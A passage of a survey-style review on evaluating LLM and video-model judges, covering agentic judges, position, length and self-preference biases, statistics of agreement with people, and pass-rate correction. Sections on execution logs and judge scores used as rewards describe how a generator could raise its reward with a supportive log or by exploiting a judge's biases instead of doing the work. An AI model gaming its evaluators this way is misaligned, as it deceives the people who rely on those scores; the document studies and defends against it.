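Agentic judges' advantage is much less consistent when they choose the better of two written answers. A survey by You and colleagues compares five agentic judges with three plain ones trained to reason before choosing. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on three standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best agentic judge | Second-best agentic judge | Best plain judge |
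|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 66.9 | 73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 51.9 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools as it reasons, was always the best agentic judge. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, each of the other four agentic judges did worse than all three plain judges. The one-point gap between the leaders on JudgeBench is too small to mean much, since it is only about six of the 620 pairs.

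These scores are weak evidence of the effect of tools, because the models and their training differ from row to row. Two of the agentic judges ran on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, while the plain judges were trained specifically to judge. Tools alone also make it hard to explain TIR-Judge's results by subject. On maths, it beat the best plain judge by 8 points on RM-Bench but lost by 11 on JudgeBench. It also led by 11 points on ordinary chat in RM-Bench, where there is usually little to calculate. Its training or base model may explain part of that lead.

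Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested tools for judging answers when the text alone might not be enough. They took pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one of each pair. Their agentic judge split both answers into separate facts, checked each fact by web search and chose between the answers. It could also run code for other kinds of answer, and it used the plain judge when no tool seemed useful.

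With a simple prompt that asked for the better answer, plain GPT-4o was right 63% of the time and the agentic version 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which also asked the model to write its own answer for comparison, the plain judge was right 78% of the time and the agentic version 80%. A study that used only one of these prompts would have found a gain of either 18 points or two, depending on the prompt.

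The two agentic scores are close partly because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool results and final decisions, changing only the plain judge that the agentic judge fell back on. The agentic judge's gain over the plain judge shrank because the plain judge improved. They found tools helped in many cases, but not all, across factual answers, code and maths.

### When the tool is the weak point

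An agentic judge can also fail to collect the evidence it needs. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages and apps, each pair built by models for the same request, with expert verdicts on which was better. Plain judges received the source code and, if they accepted images, a screenshot. The agentic judge followed a rubric, used the model UI-TARS-1.5 to click through each page, and summarised the results.

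The agentic judge, which scored each page separately, agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time. Of the 17 plain judges that also scored pages separately, only two agreed with the experts more often, the best at 63.9%. Comparing the two pages side by side made a bigger difference, raising GPT-4.1 from 60.9% to 70.3%, the best result of any automated judge. Human evaluators reached 84.6%. The agentic judge had no side-by-side version, so its 60.6% is not directly comparable with 70.3%. It also ran on a different model, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of clicking through the pages.

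Li and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to errors that build up between planning and testing. In a separate test of whether particular features worked, judges that only read the code tended to approve features that didn't work, while judges that used the page tended to miss working features because they couldn't operate them. For example, an agent that can't find a working button may report it as broken.

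### Does missing evidence explain the results?

You et al. argue that a judge needs tools when the decisive evidence is not in the material it was given. If so, tools should help a lot when the judge must inspect a file it was not given, but little when it already has all the evidence.

Part of the *AJ-Bench* pattern fits the explanation that tools help by supplying missing evidence. A trace from a slide editor mostly lists clicks at screen coordinates, so a judge can learn little from it about how the slide looks afterwards. A database trace contains commands whose effects a capable model can often work out by reading them. Tools raised F1 by 31 points on slides and 2 on databases for GPT-5 mini, and by 25 and 6 for DeepSeek. The uneven results on fixed pairs of answers also fit, if "missing evidence" includes the result of a calculation that the model can't do reliably without tools.

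Other results show that the explanation is incomplete. The behaviour of a web page is hard to see in its code, yet the agent that could click through the page had no clear advantage because it was bad at doing so. In the test on factual answers, a better prompt recovered most of the gain without outside facts. In the coding tasks, by contrast, execution traces gave the plain judge extra evidence but barely moved its average, while the agentic judge improved when it had information about which files to read.

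An agentic judge helps when it finds relevant evidence that the plain judge lacks or overlooks, and then interprets it correctly, so there is less to gain when the plain judge is strong. Gemini 3 Flash, which was already good at judging slides without tools, improved from 78.3 to 90.5, while GLM-4.7 improved from 40.0 to 80.0.

### Where generated video fits

Almost all the evidence about the film with the red coat is in the file, so the judge doesn't need to query a database to find out whether the coat changes colour. But if the judge receives only 32 frames, it can't see a blue coat that appears only between two of them. A tool that extracts more frames then supplies missing evidence, even though that evidence comes from the same film.

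The gain should therefore shrink when the plain judge is given more frames. The *AgentVidBench* results fit this prediction but can't confirm it, because the agent always used Gemini 2.5 Pro to inspect the video.

Sometimes the judge receives the relevant frame but misses the fault in it. You et al. note that visual evidence is often confined to one region of an image, or to a detail that links two kinds of input. Cropping the frame or tracking the coat could help here, much as locating the right file helped with the coding tasks. How much it helps will depend on the model's visual ability. CIGEval's image tools, for example, improved a small model far more than GPT-4o.

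Other criteria need outside evidence. The judge may need a photograph of a real station to check whether the one in the film resembles it. An agentic judge should improve only slightly on a plain judge for pacing or humour, because it is hard to think of a tool that would help.

More evidence can also make a judge worse. When judging text documents in *AJ-Bench*, GPT-5 mini scored 76.9 with screenshots and 72.2 with a written description of the screen, but only 54.5 with both. Gemini 3 Flash also did worst with both. The comparison used only 24 traces, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A video judge that receives frames, a transcript and the output of several detectors could have the same problem.

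These predictions rest mostly on results from other kinds of output. FVScore's comparison with a plain Gemini judge is more directly relevant, but FVScore changed the questions, the evidence and the number of calls all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

### Cost and waiting time

The coding study is one of the few to report costs. The full evaluation cost $30.58 with the agentic judge and $29.63 with the plain one. The plain judge made fewer calls but cost almost as much because it had no way to select relevant material. The difference in time was far larger, with the agentic judge taking 118 minutes and the plain one 11. The three experts took 86.5 hours, which would cost about $1,300 even at the $15 an hour that Zhuge and colleagues assumed.

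Other agentic judges may also cost much more than plain ones. Shi and colleagues give no figures for *AJ-Bench*, but they call the extra cost substantial and, because of it, tested four additional models on only three of the seven kinds of work.

Costs can rise quickly because many agents send their whole history to the model again at every step. If the judge starts with L tokens, adds d tokens per step and takes T steps, the total input is:

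T × L + d × T(T − 1)/2

An agentic judge that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step processes 290,000 input tokens over ten steps, 14.5 times as many as a single pass. With prompt caching that discounts cached tokens by 90%, the input cost falls to about 3.2 times that of a single pass.

Caching doesn't remove the wait between steps. Forty independent checks can run at the same time, but an adaptive judge can't choose its second check until the first has finished. Ten six-second steps therefore take a minute, however many computers are available. You et al. warn that such delays limit the use of agentic judges for live moderation and for providing rewards during training. A developer can reduce the average wait by using a plain judge for easy cases and sending only doubtful ones to the agentic judge.

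### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison should give both judges the same backbone, training, rubric and verdict format, and equally careful instructions. The prompt alone added 15 points in the test on factual answers, and side-by-side comparison added 9 for GPT-4.1 on web pages. Both judges should also get the same budget of tokens and calls. Otherwise, the agentic judge may win only because it had more chances to get the answer right.

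None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions. The coding study comes close to matching cost, apparently by accident, but not the number of calls or the waiting time. The 2026 test of DecoVal matched the number of judgments, and splitting still helped, but it concerned database queries rather than films.

Access to evidence is harder to equalise, because gathering evidence is a large part of an agentic judge's purpose. One solution is to test several versions of the same judge. The agreement figures in this table are invented.

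| Version | What the judge receives | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32 frames, one call | 60% |
| Plain, equal budget | The same 32 frames, with repeated verdicts until it has used as many tokens and calls as the agent | 64% |
| Plain, equal evidence | Everything the agent collected, in one call | 72% |
| Agentic | The film and the tools | 75% |

Here the agentic judge gains 15 points over the plain one. Repeating the plain judge's verdict gains 4 points, and giving it the evidence the agent collected gains 12, so working step by step adds only 3 points beyond the evidence. A developer could then collect the evidence with a fixed script and ask for the verdict in one call. A fifth version, with the same number of extra frames chosen at random, would show whether the agent chooses frames better than chance.

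Detecting differences of this size takes many films. Suppose that on 15% of films, exactly one of the last two judges is right. With 200 films, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.15/200), or about 2.7 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. With 1,000 films, the standard error falls to 1.2 points.

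## Which biases do judge models have, and does decomposition remove them?

A bias is a systematic error caused by something irrelevant to quality, such as which of two films the judge sees first, so taking more votes doesn't remove it. Decomposition should remove a bias when it hides the misleading cue from the judge, or when it uses a tool instead of the judge to answer the question. It should help much less when the judge still sees the cue in every narrow check.

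### The order of two answers

Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or for whichever comes second. Researchers measure it by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An unbiased judge picks the first answer in half of these verdicts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026 and reported how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the same position 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a consistent judge can still be badly biased.

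In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed when they altered one detail of a prompt, minus the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two older OpenAI models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger size and longer reasoning both reduced it.

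The same judge can behave quite differently on other material. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose purely by position in 795 cases, and it picked the second summary in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose purely by position in 106 cases and picked the second summary in 68 of them.

Scoring each film on its own removes this bias, because there is no second film. Splitting a comparison into criteria doesn't, and it could make the bias worse. Two good films may be equal on most single criteria, and Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues matter most in close decisions. They tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Across most of their tests, the cues changed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but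 only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

The researchers also split the criteria into six questions, which they put to each decision model in one request, and averaged the answers. The average bias over all their tests rose slightly for six models, stayed the same for one and fell for one, from 11.8 to 7.7 changed verdicts per 100. Judges that write out their reasoning might respond differently. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities necessarily removed position bias. It doubled the number of requests and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

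### Length and tone

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But the correlation can also be near zero if a judge rewards useful detail and penalises padding, because the two effects cancel out. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five 2026 judges were biased against it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. In a test that pads only the worse answer, this new bias would look like good judgement.

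Emotional tone had a stronger effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone biased the 2026 judges too. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

A narrow question such as "does the coat stay red?" should reduce length bias, because extra length doesn't help an answer meet the criterion. Neither study tested whether separate calls reduce length bias. Tone bias is harder to avoid, because the judge reads the same wording whichever criterion it is checking. With six questions instead of one, tone still biased all eight decision models.

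### A judge's own work

Self-preference bias is a tendency to be too generous to one's own output or to that of related models. The researchers behind *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measured it on criteria that a program can check, using only cases where the output had definitely failed:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

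A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but this involved relatively few errors because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On the medical conversations in HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, which could change a close ranking.

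When a model judges its own work, narrow criteria remove self-preference only if they leave no room for interpretation. Even objective criteria did not remove it. In the open models tested both ways, asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away. Comparing two answers directly produced much more self-preference than either method. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

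External signals can eliminate self-preference where they are enough to settle the criterion. If a program checks whether an answer contains commas, for example, self-preference can't affect the result. For generated films, a judge might favour a video whose script it wrote, or one made by a video model from the judge's own company, but none of these tests covers either case.

### Approving failed work

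In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call it agreement bias when a multimodal model is too lenient and approves an agent's flawed work. They tested judges on about 1,300 records of agents using websites and desktop software, and separately measured how often the judges caught failures and how often they accepted successes. The table also shows the effect of their two-step remedy. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what good work would look like. It then judges the full record with that description in its prompt.

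| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Failures caught, two steps | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

Separate criteria could reduce leniency by making the judge look for each requirement. On the web tasks, task-specific criteria mainly made the judge stricter. It caught 53% of failures and accepted 83% of successes, against 47% and 90% for a judge that reasoned step by step without the criteria, and balanced accuracy was about 68% for both. The two-step method reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. Majority voting raised the share of failures caught by only one percentage point, and giving the judge tools for finding outside information didn't remove the bias. Replacing the three-level verdict with a choice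 between success and failure made the bias worse, so rubrics made of yes-or-no questions may have the same problem.

The two-step method may work because the judge sets its standard before it sees what the agent did. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that when one call both wrote the rubric and scored the work, the model invented criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. Their judge writes the rubric from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It wrongly approved 1–8% of failures, while two older judges approved at least 22% and 45%. But their judge ran on GPT-5.2 and the older judges ran on o4-mini and GPT-4o, so the newer model may account for much of the improvement.

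### Detail that contradicts the picture

Multimodal judges can prefer the more detailed of two answers even when the image contradicts it. In one example from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the judge compared two answers to a question about a park's name, which the image didn't show. It preferred the answer with an invented name to the one that gave no name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image didn't show the name.

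The measure of this informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more detailed answer minus its accuracy when people preferred the less detailed one. The gap was 59.0 points for GPT-4o (85.3% − 26.3%) and 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length explains only part of the bias, since GPT-4o still had a gap of 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

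Checking each claim against the picture should help, because an invented name then counts as an error rather than a useful detail. The researchers tested a version of this in which the judge first corrects both answers using the image, merges them into one reference, and then compares the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8% and its bias fell to 44.8 points. When detail was misleading, though, it was still right only 45.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

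The choice of check also mattered. Giving GPT-4o a caption of the image, or its own answer to the question, slightly lowered its accuracy. A caption written without seeing the answers often leaves out the details the judge needs to verify. A check on the red coat should therefore be a direct question about its colour.

### Missing visible damage

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) took good images and text answers and introduced errors, such as a shadow pointing towards the light or "COEFEE" on a shop sign. They measured how often four recent judges gave the damaged version the same score as the original. When giving one plain score per image, Gemini 3.1 Pro did this 46% of the time and Qwen3.5-397B did it 55% of the time. Errors in physics and common sense were the hardest to detect.

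When judges scored each quality separately, they missed less damage, but they also reacted more to harmless edits that should not have changed the score. Separate scores should make a flaw such as a misspelt sign less likely to be overlooked than in an overall judgement, and the share of missed damage fell to 33% for Gemini and 47% for Qwen. Averaged over the four judges, separate scores raised the share of damaged images with a changed score from 48% to 61%, and the share of harmless edits with a changed score from 38% to 51%. The gap between the two shares stayed at 10.5 points.

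So the judges became more sensitive without getting better at telling damage from harmless change. This may be partly because Khan and colleagues count damage as detected if any relevant score changes, which is more likely with several scores than with one.

Comparing the damaged and original images side by side worked better. When the judges assessed each quality separately in these comparisons, they failed to choose the original 18–26% of the time. However, a developer grading a new film has no undamaged original to compare it with. The study didn't test tools, although text recognition could plausibly catch the misspelt sign.

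### When a log changes what the judge sees

An agent's description of its own work can mislead a judge about what is on screen. Xu (*Don't Read the Log*, September 2026) tested this by changing the text that accompanied generated videos while keeping the frames fixed.

Xu wrote prompts with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. Other prompts replaced the second event with a neutral action, such as holding the mug and looking out of the window. The video generator, Wan2.2, still added the second event in about a third of the clips made from these neutral prompts, so Xu labelled every clip by hand. Excluding unclear cases, 50 clips showed the second event and 59 didn't. Each judge received 16 frames per clip and had to decide whether the second event took place.

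In some tests, the judge also received a transcript of the narration, a subtitle in the frames, or an execution log claiming that the event had occurred. For clips without the event, the table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly accepted.

| Judge | Frames only | With narration | With subtitle | With log | With log, told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 37 | 19 | 78 | 63 |
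| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 47 | 54 | 90 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 17 | 10 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 15 | 27 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The log made the three open Qwen models accept most of the failures, and telling them to use only the frames did not solve the problem. The log barely affected the closed models, although Xu tested GPT-5.5 on only 34 of these clips and Claude Opus 5 on only 10. Other text could still mislead GPT-5.4-mini, since the subtitle more than doubled its false approvals.

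A log can also make a judge reject good work. When given a log describing a different action, Qwen3-VL-32B rejected every clip that showed the event, although it had accepted 82% of those clips when given only the frames.

The log in this test included a report that a check had found all the events, so some trust in it was reasonable. Xu also tried a weaker log with only the plan and a note that the generator had run successfully. On 36 failed clips, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72% with this log and 14% without it, while Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25% and 8%. The larger model was much better at ignoring a plan, but not at ignoring a false report of a check.

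Judges were more likely to give false approvals when it was unclear what the video showed. On real videos where a person was clearly doing something else, a supportive log seldom led them to approve. Generated clips often come close to showing what the user asked for, and judges most need to rely on the frames in those cases.

Another test asked whether the same person, in the same clothes, appeared in two shots. Given only the frames, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 47% of the 17 pairs with a visible change as matching. It accepted all 17 when the log included a statement that the agent had reused a locked character design. A judge could approve a blue coat in shot nine for the same reason.

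Xu's remedy is least-privilege judging. Each requirement has a label for the type of evidence that can settle it, and the judge receives only that evidence. The judge gets frames to check the coat and the trace to check whether the agent made a plan. To hide subtitles, a text detector finds and blurs the words in each frame. In one test, blurring reduced the false approval rate when a supportive subtitle was present from 50% to 14%, the same rate as with no subtitle.

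Decomposition removes the bias in this case because the misleading text never reaches the judge. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three of four questions about process and fell from 93% to 89% on the other. The method can't remove evidence that is part of the picture, such as a plan written on a whiteboard in the scene. The experiments also covered only one family of open models.

### Should a judge read the trace at all?

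The VideoWeaver judge by Wei and colleagues reads the trace by design. Xu's results aren't evidence against this for questions about the agent's process, but they conflict with it when the same judge also decides what is visible in the film. Xu points out that the judge can assess whether a film meets the request from a summary of the frames and the narration, and looks at the frames directly only if the summary seems insufficient.

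Xu reproduced VideoWeaver's setup, in which DeepSeek V4 reads a vision tool's descriptions, and found that a supportive log raised false approvals only from 6% to 9%. This small increase is reassuring for DeepSeek V4, but a developer who replaced it with a small open model would need to test again.

Some questions need evidence from both the trace and the frames, and should be split into two checks. If the user supplied a photograph of the girl, the trace can show whether the agent opened it, and the frames can show whether she resembles it.

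### Errors that decomposition adds

In a divided judge, later steps can accept an earlier tool's mistake, such as a missed cut, as fact. Xu measured this kind of effect by adding Qwen3-VL-8B's verdict on each failed clip to the trace that Qwen3-VL-32B received. False approvals by the larger model rose from 25% to 69%. Xu describes the effect with a formula:

false approvals = a + p(1 − a)b

Here a is the judge's own false-approval rate, b is the earlier checker's rate, and p is the chance that the judge follows a wrong approval it would otherwise have rejected. With a = 0.08, b = 0.72 and p = 0.92, the formula gives 0.69. If the checker had seen only the frames and wrongly approved 14%, the formula would give 0.20. A strong final judge therefore protects poorly against a weak check if it treats the check's verdict as fact. Giving the judge the original frames without the earlier verdict makes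 its assessment more independent.

Agents that share a backbone, as DirectorBench's do, also share its blind spots. Using different models helps less than one might expect. The researchers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In one panel of nine judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

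Debate can help if at least one agent detects the fault and has evidence for it. But some debate systems described by You et al. stop when the agents agree or when another round doesn't change the result. If every agent starts with the same wrong answer, such a system would stop at once and report a unanimous verdict. An agent that starts with the right answer might also switch to a confident majority's answer. The 5.1% figure comes from votes, so it doesn't show how often debate would correct or spread an error. A safer rule would require new evidence, such as more frames from the disputed shot, before an agent can change its verdict.

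### When the score becomes a reward

A biased judge does more harm when developers use its scores to train another model, because that model learns to produce whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the film. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models may exploit a judge's biases instead of improving.

Xu's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a clip gets a reward of 1 if Qwen3-VL-8B accepts it and 0 otherwise. When the model sees only the frames, the average reward is 0.96 for clips with the requested event and 0.19 for clips without it, a difference of 0.77. When it also sees a supportive log, the averages are 1.00 and 0.90, a difference of only 0.10. Adding the log to a clip without the event raises the average reward by 0.71, so an agent that controlled both the video and the log would gain almost as much from writing a supportive log as from showing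 the event.

Xu simulated a repair loop rather than training a model on these rewards. In the loop, an agent could replace a clip whenever the judge rejected it. Qwen3-VL-8B, judging with the weaker trace, accepted 72% of the failed clips before any repair. By the end it had accepted every clip, but only 28% showed the event. The agent chose to make a new clip after every rejection, so it wasn't cheating. No repair strategy could have done better, because an accepted clip never returns for repair. When the judge saw only the frames, 86% of the final clips showed the event, but the cost tripled because the agent replaced more of the failed clips.

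Andrade and colleagues found similar limits when agents used a judge's feedback to improve. With correct feedback, the success rate on web tasks rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With an ordinary multimodal judge, the success rate rose little and soon levelled off, while with the two-step judge it rose by up to 10 points. In a two-part robot task, supervision by the ordinary judge lowered the share of attempts that completed both parts from 24% to 16%, while supervision by the two-step judge raised it to 32%.

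A bias can distort a reward without changing any verdicts. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, an irrelevant cue moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. A developer who counted only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would still affect a generator trained on the probabilities. When a judge misses damage in an output, the reward stays the same when it should fall, so the generator gains nothing from fixing the fault.

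People can also manipulate judge models to inflate scores, so a judge used to set rankings or rewards needs protection from the people and systems it grades.

Splitting the reward into criteria makes it easier to see which score is rising without a real improvement. It also gives the generator more targets to exploit, and a biased judge still produces a biased reward for its criterion. The generator can also exploit an external signal that measures only a proxy for the criterion. For example, if it earns a reward for each frame in which a detector finds the red coat, it may learn to keep the coat in view at the expense of the story.

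## How can one tell whether a judge is reliable enough to use?

A judge with known flaws may still be good enough, depending on what its verdicts are for. A developer comparing two video generators needs a judge that is right on average over many films. Deciding which films to release, or using the scores as rewards, requires a judge that is right about each film. The first use depends on system-level agreement with people and the second on item-level agreement, and a judge can have one without the other.

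### Ranking systems and scoring single films

Suppose three generators each make four films, and people and a judge score them from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Human scores | Human average | Judge's scores | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 4 | 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1, but the correlation across the twelve films is only 0.36. Within each generator it is −0.5, because the judge gives its highest score to the film that people liked least. These errors cancel in the averages because they add as many points to each generator's total as they subtract. If the judge instead added two points to every film by generator A, perhaps because A's films are brighter, A would tie with C for first place however many films the developer tested.

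*Sci-VBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Experts scored 1,500 generated science videos, 150 from each of ten generators, and the judge Qwen3.5-397B scored the same videos using a detailed rubric for each. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's average scores.

| Criterion | Non-experts with the rubric, per video | Judge, per video | Judge, per generator |
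|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 0.83 | 0.74 | above 0.99 |
| Scientifically correct | 0.83 | 0.72 | above 0.99 |
| Consistent over time and space | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Averaging nearly eliminates the disagreement on the first two criteria but helps less on consistency, the criterion closest to checking the red coat. The correlation for consistency is 0.80, and it falls to 0.69 without CogVideoX1.5, the generator that both the experts and the judge scored lowest.

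*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher agreement for a benchmark that asks generators to show how a process unfolds, such as assembling a toy. Six experts compared the outputs of five systems without knowing which system made which. The systems' win rates with the experts and with the judge, GPT-5.5, had a correlation of at least 0.97 overall and on each of three separate qualities.

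With only five systems, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 runs from 0.61 to almost 1. A high correlation is also easy to get when the systems differ greatly, and scores on the full benchmark range from 5.6 to 72.8 out of 100. Suppose people give two strong systems win rates of 84% and 80%, and three weak ones 32%, 28% and 26%. A judge that reverses the order within each group, giving 80%, 84%, 26%, 28% and 32%, puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order, but the correlation between its win rates and people's is still 0.98.

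The paper also reports item-level agreement, with the judge picking the same winner as the experts in at least 86% of the comparisons where most experts chose a winner. That is good agreement, but the figure excludes the comparisons that people found too close to decide.

Averaging many verdicts doesn't always make a weak judge's ranking reliable. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine systems. Each pair also had a vote from the user. Every judge agreed poorly with those votes, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30. Kendall's τ between the human and judge rankings of the systems ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

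Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22 of 23 pairs of systems. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight of those pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Luna failed to reproduce the human preference on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts. For pairs where Luna's average favours the wrong system, more verdicts make the wrong answer look more certain.

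*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings of chatbot behavior with people's ratings. Item-level correlations between the two ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging by chatbot improved agreement substantially, but the judges still rated deference poorly.

### What human disagreement does to the yardstick

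Human scores contain errors too, so a judge's correlation with one rater understates how well it tracks the opinion that raters share. Comparing the judge with the average of several raters removes some of this noise. If the judge's average correlation with a single rater is r, and two raters correlate at h, its correlation with the average of k raters is about:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer did what the task required, the judges correlated at 0.418 with single human raters, and the raters correlated at 0.474 with each other. For the judges' correlation with the average of three raters, the formula gives 0.519, matching the measured value. That average is an easier target than a single rater, so it would be a mistake to compare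 0.519 with 0.474 and conclude that the judges were better than people.

A fair way to compare a judge with human raters is to hold out one rater and measure how closely that rater and the judge each agree with the average of the others. On this test, the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report correspond to correlations of about 0.55 for people and 0.49 for the judges.

A judge can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make systematic errors. Suppose two people each misjudge a random 10% of films. They agree on 82% of films (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that misjudges only films set at night, and misjudges all of them, also agrees with each person 82% of the time if those films make up 10% of the total. A majority vote over more people would correct their random errors, but running the judge more times would not correct its errors, and it would misjudge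 every film from a generator that makes only night scenes.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Individual judges agreed with human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80), but the judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

A judge's correlation with true quality also depends on how much quality varies in the test set. Suppose a judge's score equals a film's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + 1), or 0.71. If the developer tests the judge only on good films, and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.5/√(0.25 + 1), or 0.45, even though the judge's errors are no larger. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*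 (2026), both the judge and the human experts gave scores so close to the maximum that there was little variation to correlate.

A low correlation on a narrow range may therefore be weak evidence that the judge is unreliable, but people who score the same films face the same range. In *Sci-VBench*, non-experts reached a correlation of 0.80 on consistency and the judge reached only 0.55, so a narrow range can't explain the judge's result.

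### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often report the share of outputs that a judge passes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good films and 20% of bad ones, and 60% of a generator's films are good. The judge correctly passes 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of all films and mistakenly passes another 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, so the pass rate is 65%. For a second generator with 70% good films, the pass rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%, so the measured gap between the generators is 7.5 points, although the true gap is 10.

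If θ is the true share of good films, a the share of good films that the judge passes, and b the share of bad films that it fails, the reported rate p is:

p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b) = (1 − b) + θ(a + b − 1)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the first generator, this gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 60%, and for the second 70%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge in this example overestimates the share of good films when the true share is below 80% and underestimates it when the true share is above 80%.

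The correction assumes that a and b are the same for the films being judged as for the films used to estimate them. Using one pair of values to compare two generators therefore assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both, which may be false if one generator's faults are subtler. Suppose 60% of each generator's films are good, but the judge fails only 60% of the second generator's bad films. It passes 65% of the first generator's films and 73% of the second's. Applying the first generator's error rates to both gives corrected estimates of 60% and 70.7%, so the correction widens a false gap of 8 points to almost 11.

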